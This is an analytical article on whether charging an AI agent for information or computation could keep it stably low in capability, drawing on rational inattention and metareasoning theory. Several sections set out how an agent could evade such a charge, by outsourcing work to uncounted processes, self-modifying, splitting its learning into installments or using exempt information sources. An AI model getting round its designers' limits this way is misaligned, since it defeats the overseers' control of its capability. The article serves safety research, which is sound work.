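# Can penalizing an agent's own cognition produce stable low-capability agents?

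## Charging an agent for thinking, and what would count as success

A cognition penalty is a term in an artificial agent's objective that lowers the objective's value as the agent uses more information or computation. The agent then gains from further thinking only while the expected improvement in its decisions outweighs the added penalty. Economists use the same device to describe people with limited attention, and machine-learning engineers use it to make language models write shorter answers. Some AI safety researchers have proposed using it to keep a system's capability low.

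In the plainest version of the proposal, which the AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit made in 2022, reasoning is penalized by having every bit-flip in the system reduce utility. The penalty "could be very small initially but get steeper fast". Kulveit gave no formula and did not say what counts as part of "the system". The idea was the fourth of fifteen short items that Kulveit wrote in about 40 minutes in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022). Yudkowsky had challenged readers of the forum LessWrong to list design principles for corrigibility, roughly the property of an AI system that lets its makers correct it or shut it down. He had in mind a "Bounded Thing" that carries out one task, or one class of tasks, without destroying the world.

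Taylor et al. (2016) had earlier suggested looking for a regularizer, an added term that penalizes a system for displaying high intelligence. They wanted it to make the system finish its task quickly and with little waste, not merely to make it less intelligent. They also pointed out that nobody yet knew how to measure the intelligence a system displays.

### Why anyone wants a limited agent

Arbital's *Limited AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, argues that a generally intelligent system needs only modest abilities if it performs jobs of limited scope for a user. If a job needs little search through possible plans, the designers can leave out a wider search and don't have to guarantee that its results would be safe.

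The entry describes two obstacles. One is that more cognitive power helps with almost any goal, so an agent has a reason to acquire it even if its designers never mentioned it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) popularized the general claim, called the instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate goals serve a very wide range of final goals. Taylor et al., relaying an earlier argument by Steve Omohundro, list improved cognitive capacity among these intermediate goals, along with self-protection and acquiring resources. A designer who wants a limited agent therefore has to counter this incentive wherever it arises.

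Philosophers dispute how much the thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats cognitive enhancement as a way of gaining power and finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But Tarsney also proves that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is more skeptical, arguing that the leading arguments fail to establish that agents would pursue convergent goals to catastrophic lengths. The case for a cognition penalty, however, requires only that a little more thinking usually helps an agent achieve its goals, since that is enough to carry the agent past whatever level its designers judged safe.

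The other obstacle Arbital describes is that abilities in different domains tend to come from one general architecture. There are no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so a designer can't weaken one and leave the other strong. A penalty on thinking avoids this difficulty because it applies to all thought alike, but for the same reason it can't suppress dangerous abilities while sparing useful ones. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz wants a system with that selectivity, strong enough in one domain to be valuable and too weak elsewhere to do great damage.

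### Objectives, rewards and budgets

Tarsney roughly defines an agent as a system that has goals in the world and beliefs about it, and that acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. Its objective is the quantity it tries to make large. Decision theorists write the objective as a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares expected utilities, which are the averages of those numbers weighted by probability. A policy specifies what the agent does at each choice. In reinforcement learning, instead of writing the policy by hand, engineers let the system act, score the results with a numerical reward, and adjust the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common.

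Engineers can apply a penalty either to the quantity the agent maximizes while it works or to the reward that shapes it during training. An agent trained with the penalty in its reward may simply have acquired a habit of brevity, and it won't necessarily value brevity itself. Another contributor to the 2022 thread similarly distinguished principles that guide designers from targets that a system optimizes as it runs, and warned that some of the principles would be actively dangerous as targets.

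A budget enforced from outside limits an agent's thinking without changing its goals. Game designers cap the search depth of computer opponents so that people can enjoy playing against them, as Taylor et al. note, and evaluators cut an AI agent off after a set number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The capped agent would still do better with more thinking, so it stands to gain from any way around the cap. An agent under a working penalty has no such reason to think more, because it already thinks as much as is worthwhile at the current penalty rate. It does have a reason to lower the measured penalty, which need not mean thinking less. It also thinks more when a task is more valuable, since higher stakes justify more thought at the same penalty rate. Kulveit's steepening penalty would work more like a budget, because beyond some point hardly any stakes would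 justify another step.

### What to count

Kulveit's bit-flips measure physical computation, so they are closer to processor steps or joules than to the bits that information theory uses to measure knowledge. Designers could penalize several other quantities instead, but each leaves something out.

| Charged quantity | One unit | What the charge leaves uncounted |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of information | A fixed reduction in the agent's uncertainty | The computation that turns information into a decision |
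| Search steps | One more option or position examined | Better judgment inside each step |
| Tokens | One fragment of text read or written | Computation per token; programs and experiments the agent sets running |
| Seconds | Time on the clock | Work done in parallel; faster hardware |
| Energy | One joule drawn by the hardware | Energy drawn by machines outside the meter; chips that do more per joule |

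Limits on an agent's thinking are hard to convert from one unit to another. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared published limits on AI agents and found some in tokens, some in turns and some in clock time. For two of their seven benchmarks, they could only estimate the token equivalent, by checking how many tokens their own runs had used when the published limit would have taken effect. They also found that splitting a budget among several parallel attempts worked best on question-and-answer tasks and worst on tasks where the agent changes a persistent environment as it goes. A penalty per second would barely increase with extra parallel attempts, so it would restrain the same agent much less on question-and-answer tasks than on tasks with a persistent environment.

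Most of these measures also miss work done in advance. A commenter replying to Kulveit in the 2022 thread argued that penalizing computation would reduce a system's generality as well as its total thinking. For a known mix of inputs, the fastest way to decide is to look up the answer in a table arranged as a binary tree, which hardly generalizes at all. The most general method is to simulate whatever process produces the inputs, which takes an enormous amount of computation. A penalty pushes the system toward the table. That may well make it safer, but somebody has to fill in the table beforehand, and a penalty on run-time computation does not cover that work.

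### Capability as a curve

When an agent is penalized for thinking, a single score no longer describes what it can do. METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, writes capability as a function s(x), the score an agent reaches after using an amount x of money, tokens or time. This function is the performance-cost curve. Given how much score is worth relative to x, one can find the best point on the curve. With a constant penalty of λ per unit of thinking, the agent maximizes s(x) − λx. If the curve is smooth and flattens out, the agent stops where the slope s′(x) equals λ.

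The price λ sets the slope of the score curve at which the agent stops thinking, but not the score it has reached by then. METR notes that many results on language models show scores rising roughly with the logarithm of spending, so an illustrative curve is s(x) = a ln(1 + x), with a greater than λ. The agent uses a/λ − 1 units of thought and scores a ln(a/λ). If an improvement makes each unit of thought go twice as far, the curve becomes a ln(1 + 2x). At the same price, the agent now uses a/λ − ½ units, and its score rises by a ln 2. Because it uses only half a unit more than before, someone watching only the charge would notice almost no change. To bring the score back down, the designers would have to double the price, and double it again after the next such improvement.

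If complete success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent penalized λ per unit of thinking never gains by using more than 1/λ units, because the penalty would then exceed the value of success. This limits only the thinking that the penalty counts, and how much the agent can accomplish within the limit depends on how its success varies with thinking.

METR has also reduced the curve to a single figure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents have tended to do better at small budgets and humans at large ones, so the two curves cross. In July 2026 METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Using interviews with two prolific contributors and a model's estimates of the effort behind each entry, METR estimated that people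 spend about $2,500 of labor for each 1% of speedup. It then ran six AI models on the problem, spending up to $10,000 on a run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvement that held up, while the other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

These figures are uncertain. If human progress costs $1,000 per 1% instead of $2,500, the horizon of the best model, Opus 4.8, drops from $3,300 to $120. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a charge on tokens alone would have missed most of the spending. The horizon is also a property of the curve, so charging an agent for thinking does not change it. If a charged agent's horizon lengthens after it is retrained or rewrites its own code, its capability has grown even if its spending has not.

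### Painting one car pink

Proponents of a cognition penalty want mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping. The LessWrong entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. A low-impact agent tries to change as little else as possible, but it may try as hard as it can, searching through bizarre plans for one that reduces its impact slightly further. If the designers' measure of impact contains a subtle flaw, a search that intense is likely to find it.

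Satisficing, or settling for good enough, is not the same as mildness either. Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. More pink cars add nothing, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still ranks above one with a 0.999 chance, so the agent may keep using resources to raise that chance. The designers could have it accept any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. This rule permits mild plans but does not require them, because a plan to turn all reachable matter into pink cars also meets the threshold.

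Penalizing thought gives an agent a reason it otherwise lacks to stop looking for better plans. Raising the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 is worth 0.0009, so the agent won't look for the better plan if the penalty for finding it would be larger than that. But the penalty applies to finding plans, not to carrying them out. Taylor et al. imagine a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence, and observe that the first strategy it considers might be to make as many as is physically possible. Because that extreme plan takes almost no thought to find, a cognition penalty would do little to discourage it. The penalty therefore has to work by keeping the agent too weak to carry out such a plan.

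### Three tests

To produce a stable low-capability agent, a penalty on thinking must lower what the agent can do. That limit must hold even when the agent can modify itself or delegate work, and it must persist through further training.

An agent that thinks less is not necessarily less capable, since a charge may only remove wasted thinking. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the token budgets of leading models. No model completed a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score leveled off within the usual budget. A charge that only cut token use beyond that point would save money without making the agent less capable. AISI imposed these budgets from outside, so the results show how much ability depends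 on thinking, but not whether an internal charge would keep an agent's thinking low.

Self-modification covers any change that an agent makes, directly or through others, to its own program, goals or hardware. The hard requirement is reflective stability, which means the agent must prefer to keep its way of choosing, not merely tolerate it. A satisficer is content to build another satisficer, but it may be equally content to build a maximizer. An agent penalized for thinking might likewise hand its problem to another process whose thinking doesn't count toward the penalty. Taylor et al. point out that if designers could remove the incentives to self-modify and to outsource computation, they could tune a system's capabilities to be just good enough, without worrying that it would later acquire more.

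Further training can make an agent more capable with the same amount of thinking, even if the penalty on thinking doesn't change. With the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that one recent model could reliably handle cyber tasks that take a person about 40 minutes, and put the current frontier at roughly two hours. The improvement is uneven, and newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks. Training can also substitute for thinking at run time. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cutting training compute by a factor of ten means using roughly 25 times as much compute at run time. Conversely, a developer who trains a model with ten times the compute could expect the same performance with about 4% of the run-time penalty.

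## Theory of agents that pay for information

Rational inattention is an economic theory of agents who choose how much to learn before they act, given a penalty on learning. It exactly describes one kind of cognition penalty, a penalty on bits of information, for an agent that treats the penalty as fixed and cannot tamper with it.

The economist Christopher Sims first modeled inattention by limiting the information a person could use, rather than by penalizing its use. In *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), a person's actions depend on observations only through a communication channel of finite capacity. A channel is a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and the probability of each output given each input. Its capacity is the most information it can carry. Sims wanted to explain why people respond slowly and erratically to economic news that they could easily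 look up. In *Rational Inattention*, Sims (2006) argued that one limit on attention could replace the many separate costs and delays that economists had been adding to their models.

Later economists often replaced the limit with a penalty, λ, which *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines as the payoff a person gives up for each unit of information acquired. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) works out how an agent facing such a penalty picks one action from a list.

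### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain an agent is about something. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. For M equally likely possibilities this is ln M, so a fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, so one bit is about 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.325 nats, less than a fair coin's, because its result is easier to guess.

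Mutual information is the average drop in one variable's entropy from observing another. The mutual information between the state of the world and an agent's action is how much, on average, seeing the action reduces an onlooker's uncertainty about the state. It is zero if the agent does the same thing in every state, and one bit if the agent always calls a fair coin correctly.

Matějka and McKay prove that measuring an agent's learning by its actions loses no information. An agent that acquires information optimally never distinguishes between two signals that would lead it to the same action, so its action reveals everything it learned. They also interpret the cost of information as proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the agent needs to ask, if it learns by asking such questions and each one costs the same.

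### The objective and its solution

Write w for the state, g(w) for the agent's prior probability of that state, and U(a, w) for the utility of action a in it. The agent chooses P(a|w), the probability of taking each action in each state. Averaging over states gives P(a), the action's overall frequency. The agent maximizes

Σ g(w) P(a|w) U(a, w) − λ Σ g(w) P(a|w) ln [P(a|w) / P(a)],

where both sums run over all states and actions. The first sum is expected utility. The second is the mutual information between state and action, and λ converts it into utility.

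To solve the problem, fix a state and consider moving a little probability from one action to another. At the optimum no such move helps, so for every action the agent uses, the quantity U(a, w) − λ ln [P(a|w) / P(a)] must be the same. Rearranging and taking exponentials gives

P(a|w) = P(a) e^(U(a,w)/λ) / Σ P(b) e^(U(b,w)/λ),

with the sum in the denominator running over all actions b. The chance of an action is therefore proportional to its overall frequency times exp(utility/λ). When λ is very large the exponential terms are all close to 1, and the agent ignores the state and takes whichever action looks best in advance. As λ shrinks towards zero the best action in each state takes over.

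The formula is incomplete because the agent also chooses the frequencies P(a). Matějka and McKay show that the agent picks them to maximize the expected value of λ ln Σ P(a) e^(U(a,w)/λ). This problem has no general closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it easily. When nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, the frequencies are equal and cancel, which leaves the logit formula that statisticians have long used to describe choices.

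The penalty per unit of information, λ, determines the quality of the final decision more directly than it determines the amount of learning. In *Rational Inattention*, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) consider a manager who sets a price without knowing the ideal one and loses r times the square of the error. Suppose the manager's uncertainty about the ideal price is normally distributed with variance V. If V is above λ/(2r), the manager learns just enough to reduce the variance to that level, however large V was. Otherwise, the manager learns nothing.

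### Raising the stakes

Suppose there are two equally likely states and two actions. The agent gains s if its action matches the state and nothing otherwise, and each nat of information it acquires reduces its payoff by λ = 1. The formula gives an accuracy of e^s / (e^s + 1).

| Stake s | Accuracy | Information bought, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.65 |
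| 10 | 99.995% | 0.69 |

The agent never needs more than 0.693 nats, which is enough to determine the answer with certainty. At a stake of 1, it acquires about a sixth of this and is wrong more than a quarter of the time. At a stake of 10, it is wrong about once in 22,000 tries.

Only the ratio of stake to price enters the formula. As Matějka and McKay point out, multiplying every payoff by k has the same effect on behavior as dividing the price by k. To hold the agent at 73.1% when the stake rises from 1 to 10, its designers would have to raise the price tenfold. A price that keeps an agent careless on small tasks hardly restrains it on a task worth a thousand times as much. To set the price correctly, the designers would need to know in advance how much the agent will value each task.

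Under Sims's original capacity limit, by contrast, the same agent capped at 0.11 nats has an accuracy of 73.1% at every stake. Within a single problem, the cap is equivalent to some price on information, which economists call its shadow price. This shadow price rises with the stakes.

### A bound on information, and what it does not bound

The theory offers one firm guarantee. An agent whose best and worst possible payoffs differ by R acquires at most R/λ of information, just as an agent whose success is worth 1 never gains by using more than 1/λ units of thought. The guarantee fails if the agent's utility has no upper limit.

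The formula also implies that, in any state, the agent is at most e^(R/λ) times as likely to take a given action as it is on average across states. This factor is 2.7 when R/λ = 1, so the agent can barely depart from its habits, and about 22,000 when R/λ = 10.

Neither limit is a good guide to what the agent can bring about. Twenty bits, or 13.9 nats, are enough to pick one plan out of 2²⁰, or about a million. Suppose exactly one of those plans works, all look equally promising beforehand, and success is worth s. At λ = 1, the agent finds the working plan about 2% of the time when s is 10, 53% when s is 14, and 99.8% when s is 20. To succeed as often among a trillion plans, the agent would need s to be only about 14 higher, because the number of bits required grows with the logarithm of the number of plans.

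Twenty bits are enough to find a working plan in a list of about a million, because each bit can answer a yes-or-no question that halves the list, such as "Is the working plan in the first half?" The agent is penalized for each answer it receives, but the source of the answer must know enough to give it, and the penalty doesn't cover how the source acquired that knowledge.

The charge also doesn't depend on the consequences of an answer. Sims (2006) describes the head of a drug company who might approve a clinical trial, commission a focus group to choose between two packages, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If each question has two equally likely answers, each answer provides exactly one bit. Sims's point was that bits are a poor measure of what an investigation costs, but they are an equally poor measure of what the agent can do with the answer.

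### What the agent gets free

The information charge in these models does not apply to inference from known facts. Suppose an agent already knows a 600-digit number and wants its prime factors. The number determines the factors, so their Shannon entropy is zero once the number is known. Finding them might take more computation than anyone has available, but there is no charge, because the agent in the model updates its beliefs perfectly and at once. For an AI system with a large store of data, most of what people would call thinking is inference of this kind.

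The model also does not penalize planning what to learn. The agent selects the best of all conceivable strategies for gathering information, even though its cognition is supposed to be limited. Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that the theory is an "as-if" model, best suited to repeated decisions, where people may have found a good strategy through experience or evolution. They doubt that it describes quick, unfamiliar decisions, such as how to react when the car in front spins out of control. An artificial agent could acquire its strategy in training, where the penalty would not apply.

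The information penalty applies only to how actions vary with the state. It doesn't apply to habits contained in P(a) or to knowledge that holds in every case, so an agent that carries out the same plan every time incurs no penalty, however elaborate the plan is. In one respect, though, an information penalty is stricter than a penalty on computation. For example, a lookup table that responds differently to each input does very little computing, but it incurs the full information penalty for that variation.

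In the two-state example, better background knowledge moves the agent's performance-cost curve. Suppose the stake and the price stay at 1, but one state is more likely than the other. If the likelier state has a prior probability below 73.1%, the agent buys just enough information to be right 73.1% of the time, and it needs less information as the prior rises. Above 73.1%, it buys none and always bets on the likelier state. An agent with a 95% prior is therefore right 95% of the time and pays nothing, while an agent with an even prior pays for 0.11 nats of information to be right 73.1% of the time.

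In *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2019) found that agents under a Shannon limit also tend to settle on a few discrete actions, which persist when the same problem comes up again. For example, a shop free to charge any price might alternate between a regular price and a sale price. Such an agent stops fine-tuning, but its remaining actions need not be mild, because it chooses them to serve its goals. A designer could instead fix the reference frequencies by hand, which would turn the charge into a penalty for departing from a default policy.

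The basic model also assumes that the agent already knows its options. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) includes a cost for identifying the options as well as for learning the state. When options are hard to identify, the agent's choices shift towards the characteristics that are most common in the environment, and it sometimes gets an outcome that is worse in every respect than another available one.

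Finally, a penalty on information can fail if it exempts any source. Sims (2006) criticized several financial models for "back-door information flows". The models limited how well investors could study assets but let them observe market prices exactly. An exact real number has infinitely many digits and can carry unlimited information, so the models did not actually limit what investors could learn.

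### Tests on people

Economists devised the theory for people and have tested it on them. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed students screens of 100 red and blue balls. In one experiment, either 49 or 51 of the balls were red, with equal probability, and the student had to say which. There was no time limit, so students could get every answer right by counting, but very few counted. Correct answers earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, depending on the round, and each point added to the student's chance of winning $40. Each of the 52 students saw 50 screens at every reward level.

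Average accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. The students were therefore adjusting their effort to the stakes, which an agent with a fixed capacity would not do. For 81% of them, Dean and Neligh found no significant departure from the general theory, so some cost of attention could explain their choices. This test was easy to pass because it mainly required students to get no less accurate as the reward rose and to make sensible use of what they had seen.

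A second experiment, with 28 students, tested a stranger prediction, that adding an option can make an existing one more popular. Students could take a safe 50 points or gamble on an option that gave slightly more in one state and less in the other, so most had little reason to look closely. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that gave 100 points in one state and nothing in the other, which made it worth finding out the state. In the state where the original gamble was the best choice, students now picked it 55.6% of the time, up from 28.3%. This increase could not happen if people simply had noisy preferences or a fixed quality of perception.

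The cost function that Sims, Matějka and McKay used, a constant cost per nat of information, did worse. It predicts that someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should be right more than 99.999% of the time for 95 points. Students' accuracy rose more slowly than that. Averaging over students with different costs could explain some of the difference, but it also appeared in individuals. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons, each between one student's accuracy at two reward levels. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than a constant cost predicts in 66 of them, and significantly faster in 8.

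The constant penalty per bit also implies that all distinctions of equal practical importance are equally hard to make. In another experiment, however, the number of red balls varied more widely around 50, and the 23 students made more mistakes when it was close to 50. Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that entropy is a suitable measure for an agent who can ask someone knowledgeable which color is more common. An agent who has to inspect the balls can't get only the one useful bit.

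People also misjudge how much attention is worthwhile. *A check for rational inattention* (2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of finding a better move by thinking longer with the loss of time for later moves. Strong players balanced the two, but weak players spent too long on their moves. Bronchetti and colleagues concluded from experiments that people may be uncertain or systematically biased about their own attention costs, and that experience doesn't necessarily correct the bias. Designers can tell an artificial agent exactly what penalty it faces for using information, but the agent still has to estimate what a piece of information will be worth before it has it.

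### Other ways of charging for information

These failures matter differently to a designer than to an economist, because an economist wants the cost function that people actually have, while a designer can impose any computable one. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, by Caplin, Dean and Leahy, describes the Shannon model as an ideal form of attention-constrained choice and offers generalizations in which agents respond less to incentives. Someone trying to keep an agent limited would hope for that weaker response, even though it is a flaw in a student looking at colored balls.

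Here is the two-state example again under four kinds of charge, each set so that the agent is right 73.1% of the time when the stake is 1.

| Stake | Constant price per nat | Constant price per repeated test | Charge on the cube of information | Fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.6% | 76.3% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.2% | 81.0% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 97.3% | 84.8% | 73.1% |

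*The Cost of Information* (2018) develops a cost under which every independent repetition of a test costs as much as the first. Under mutual information, evidence on a yes-or-no question with even odds costs at most one bit in total, so the hundredth repetition adds almost nothing. The constant cost per repetition makes near-certainty much more costly, and when the stakes s are high, the error rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/s instead of exponentially. By contrast, *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) generalizes mutual information so that an agent may learn an important fact with complete certainty, which never happens when the agent faces a constant cost per nat.

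If the cost is the cube of the information, each further nat costs more than the last, much like under the steepening penalty that Kulveit proposed. A cubic cost is also close to one that fits human behavior. When Dean and Neligh let the cost be some power of mutual information, a power of about 4.2 best fit the reward experiment. The best-fitting power fell to about 3 when they added the experiment with more varied numbers of balls and included an extra cost for telling neighboring numbers apart. A cost based on a different generalization of entropy fit the combined data slightly better.

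A practical difficulty with all charges based on the agent's beliefs is that the charge for the same test depends on what the agent already believes. Under mutual information, the charge for a perfect test of a yes-or-no question is 0.693 nats if the agent considers both answers equally likely, but 0.056 nats if it is already 99% sure of one. *Experimental Cost of Information* (2022) shows that in many cases such charges are inconsistent with a model in which the experiments themselves have a price, and identifies this as the source of the trouble economists have had applying rational inattention to games. To calculate the charge, a designer would need to know the agent's beliefs as well as which tests it ran.

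The effect of a charge that grows more steeply as the agent learns more also depends on whether the designers add up everything the agent learns before applying it. Under a cubic charge, acquiring information in two separate halves incurs a quarter of the charge for acquiring it all at once. If the designers charge for each acquisition separately, the agent can avoid most of the charge by learning in small installments.

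## Theory of agents that pay for each step of search

A penalty on information doesn't apply to inference, so an agent could factor a 600-digit number without being penalized. A penalty on each step of search covers such work. The theory of such step penalties comes from metareasoning, the study of how an agent should decide what to think about and when to stop.

A game-playing program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves but can't examine them all. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each step of search as a decision, like the choice of a move. The program should take another step only while the expected gain outweighs the time the step takes.

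### The value of one more step

A step of thinking has value only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose an agent knows that action A is worth 0.6 and believes that action B is worth 0.5 on average. One more step would reveal B's true value, which is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The agent would switch to B in the first case and stay with A in the second, so its expected value with the step is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. That is 0.15 more than A is worth, so the agent should take the step if the penalty c is less than 0.15. If B's true value could only be 0.55 or 0.45, the agent would choose A either way, and the step would gain nothing.

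*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) summarizes the ideal rule from Russell and Wefald's later book. The agent keeps performing whichever computation has the highest value, after subtracting a penalty for the time it takes, until all these values are negative. Then it takes the action that currently looks best.

The rule is hard to follow because some steps help only in combination with later ones. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the full value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs it and continues optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. To calculate that, the agent would have to plan all its future thinking. Russell and Wefald instead had their program evaluate each step as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption fails in general, but their program still soundly beat a standard search program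 at Othello while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same method to evaluate positions. Weighing the cost of each step made the program play better for a given amount of computation, so an agent that weighs a penalty on computation may also become more capable for the amount it uses.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, explain that the one-step rule tends to stop too early because an agent often needs several steps to change its mind. They prove that the optimal rule never stops where the one-step rule would continue. An agent that learns to plan its thinking further ahead may therefore think longer under the same penalty for each step.

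They also prove that the average number of steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the penalty per step. Perfect information is worth 0.15 in the example of A and B, so with a penalty of 0.01 the agent takes no more than 15 steps on average, whatever the steps are. Some problems also have a firm limit on the number of steps in every run. For instance, the agent might have to choose between an option of known value and one with an unknown success rate, with every rate equally likely beforehand. If it can simulate the unknown option at a penalty of c each time, it never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, or 22 when c is 0.01.

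Other problems have no such limit. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and one whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. Each simulated success of the second option doubles the odds that it is the better one, and each failure halves them. If successes and failures keep alternating, the agent learns nothing overall, and it keeps simulating if the penalty per step is low enough. Long runs are rare, since the chance of still being undecided falls by more than half with every two simulations. But the agent ignores past penalties when deciding whether to continue, because it can't recover them, so its total penalty may exceed the value of the decision. The ceiling of 1/λ units for an agent whose success is worth 1 therefore applies to average computation. To cap every run, designers would need a fixed limit on computation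 as well as a penalty.

### Deciding whether to think

Working out whether another step is worthwhile also takes thought. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. The person could pick an amount, or first choose a method for picking one, or first choose a way of choosing a method, and so on without end. Each level takes more thought than the last, and further levels soon add very little.

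Even the first level of metareasoning can require a lot of computation. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* shows that dividing thinking time optimally among several problems is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, similarly observe that deciding what to compute is often harder than solving the original problem.

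In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that a perfectly rational agent should never calculate if calculation is penalized. Suppose an agent can go left, go right, or calculate which is better and then go that way. Calculating leads to one of the other two options, but with a penalty added. A perfectly rational agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it gains nothing by calculating. A penalty on calculation can guide only an agent that is uncertain about the results of its own calculations, and standard decision theory does not describe such an agent.

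Models of metareasoning avoid the regress by leaving out some of the thinking. Russell and Wefald's program chose its steps using an approximation that took little computation. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) accepts that the highest level of reasoning will be less than optimal. Russell and Subramanian leave the problem to the designers, who look for the program that performs best on given hardware in a given environment. The agent then runs that program without checking whether each thought is worthwhile. Its capability therefore depends on its hardware, because the best program is generally different on a faster machine.

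The designers of a cognition penalty face a similar choice. If they penalize only the main search, the agent can do unlimited work deciding how to search. Penalizing every processor step closes this gap, but the designers can then no longer assume that the agent responds to the penalty as the theory predicts, because finding the best response would itself take too much computation.

### Games in which computation has a price

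The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass extended the idea to situations with several agents. In their paper *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), each player chooses a program to play the game, and the player's payoff depends on both the result and the program's complexity, which can mean its running time, memory use, length or some mixture of these.

In one of their examples, a single player sees a random 31-digit odd number. The player earns 2 for saying correctly whether it is prime, loses 1,000 for a wrong answer and earns 1 for declining to answer. The player also loses 2 if its program runs for two units of time or more, and every primality test takes at least that long. A correct answer found by testing therefore nets 0, and the best program declines every time.

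The charge makes this player look incapable, but only while there is no quick way to find the answer. For any particular number, the best program already contains the right answer and prints it at once. Halpern and Pass also consider a version in which computation has no charge up to a time limit. A test that uses random numbers might finish within the limit even if every test without them takes too long. With these payoffs, the player should use such a test if the test errs less than about once in 1,000 tries. A programmer who found one would turn an agent that declines every question into one that answers almost all of them correctly, at the same charge.

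In another of their examples, a penalty on memory leaves the players better off. Two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, for a fixed number of rounds N. Each earns 3 in a round if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player loses 5. Without a penalty, the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, is for both to defect in every round. If each player instead copies the other's previous move (tit for tat), the best way to exploit this is to defect only in the last round, which gains 2 but requires counting the rounds. If payoffs are multiplied by δ each round, that gain shrinks to 2δᴺ, so a memory penalty of that size is enough to make counting unprofitable. For 50 rounds and δ = 0.9, it is about 0.01. With this penalty, two simple programs can cooperate throughout and earn far more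 than two sophisticated ones. The penalty would stop working if a clock in the environment showed the round number, because the players would no longer need memory to count.

Penalizing computation can also remove stability. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random. Halpern and Pass penalize random programs slightly more than programs that always play the same move. Each player then prefers some fixed move to randomizing, but the opponent can beat any fixed move, so no equilibrium exists. Halpern and Pass show that if randomizing carries no extra penalty, an equilibrium is guaranteed under natural conditions.

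Like the theory of rational inattention, these models do not penalize planning. Halpern and Pass state that they do not penalize players for working out which program is best.

### Drawing plans at random

Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) applies metareasoning directly to mild optimization. Kinniment imagines a machine that prints tickets bearing random numbers between 0 and 1. A player pays for each ticket and can cash in only the highest. Similarly, an agent might pay c for each plan it thinks of and evaluates, then carry out the best one.

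Suppose each plan's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the best plan so far is worth b. A new plan is better with probability 1 − b, and when it is better, the average improvement is (1 − b)/2. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore (1 − b)²/2. The agent should stop once this is no greater than c, which happens when b reaches

1 − √(2c).

At c = 0.02 the threshold is 0.8. One plan in five meets it, so the agent expects to draw 5 plans, for a total penalty of 0.10. The value of the plan it accepts is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, so it averages 0.9. Subtracting the penalty leaves the agent with 0.8 on average, the same as the threshold.

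At c = 0.005 the threshold rises to 0.9. The agent draws 10 plans on average, for a total penalty of 0.05. The plan it accepts averages 0.95, so its expected net value is 0.9, again equal to the threshold.

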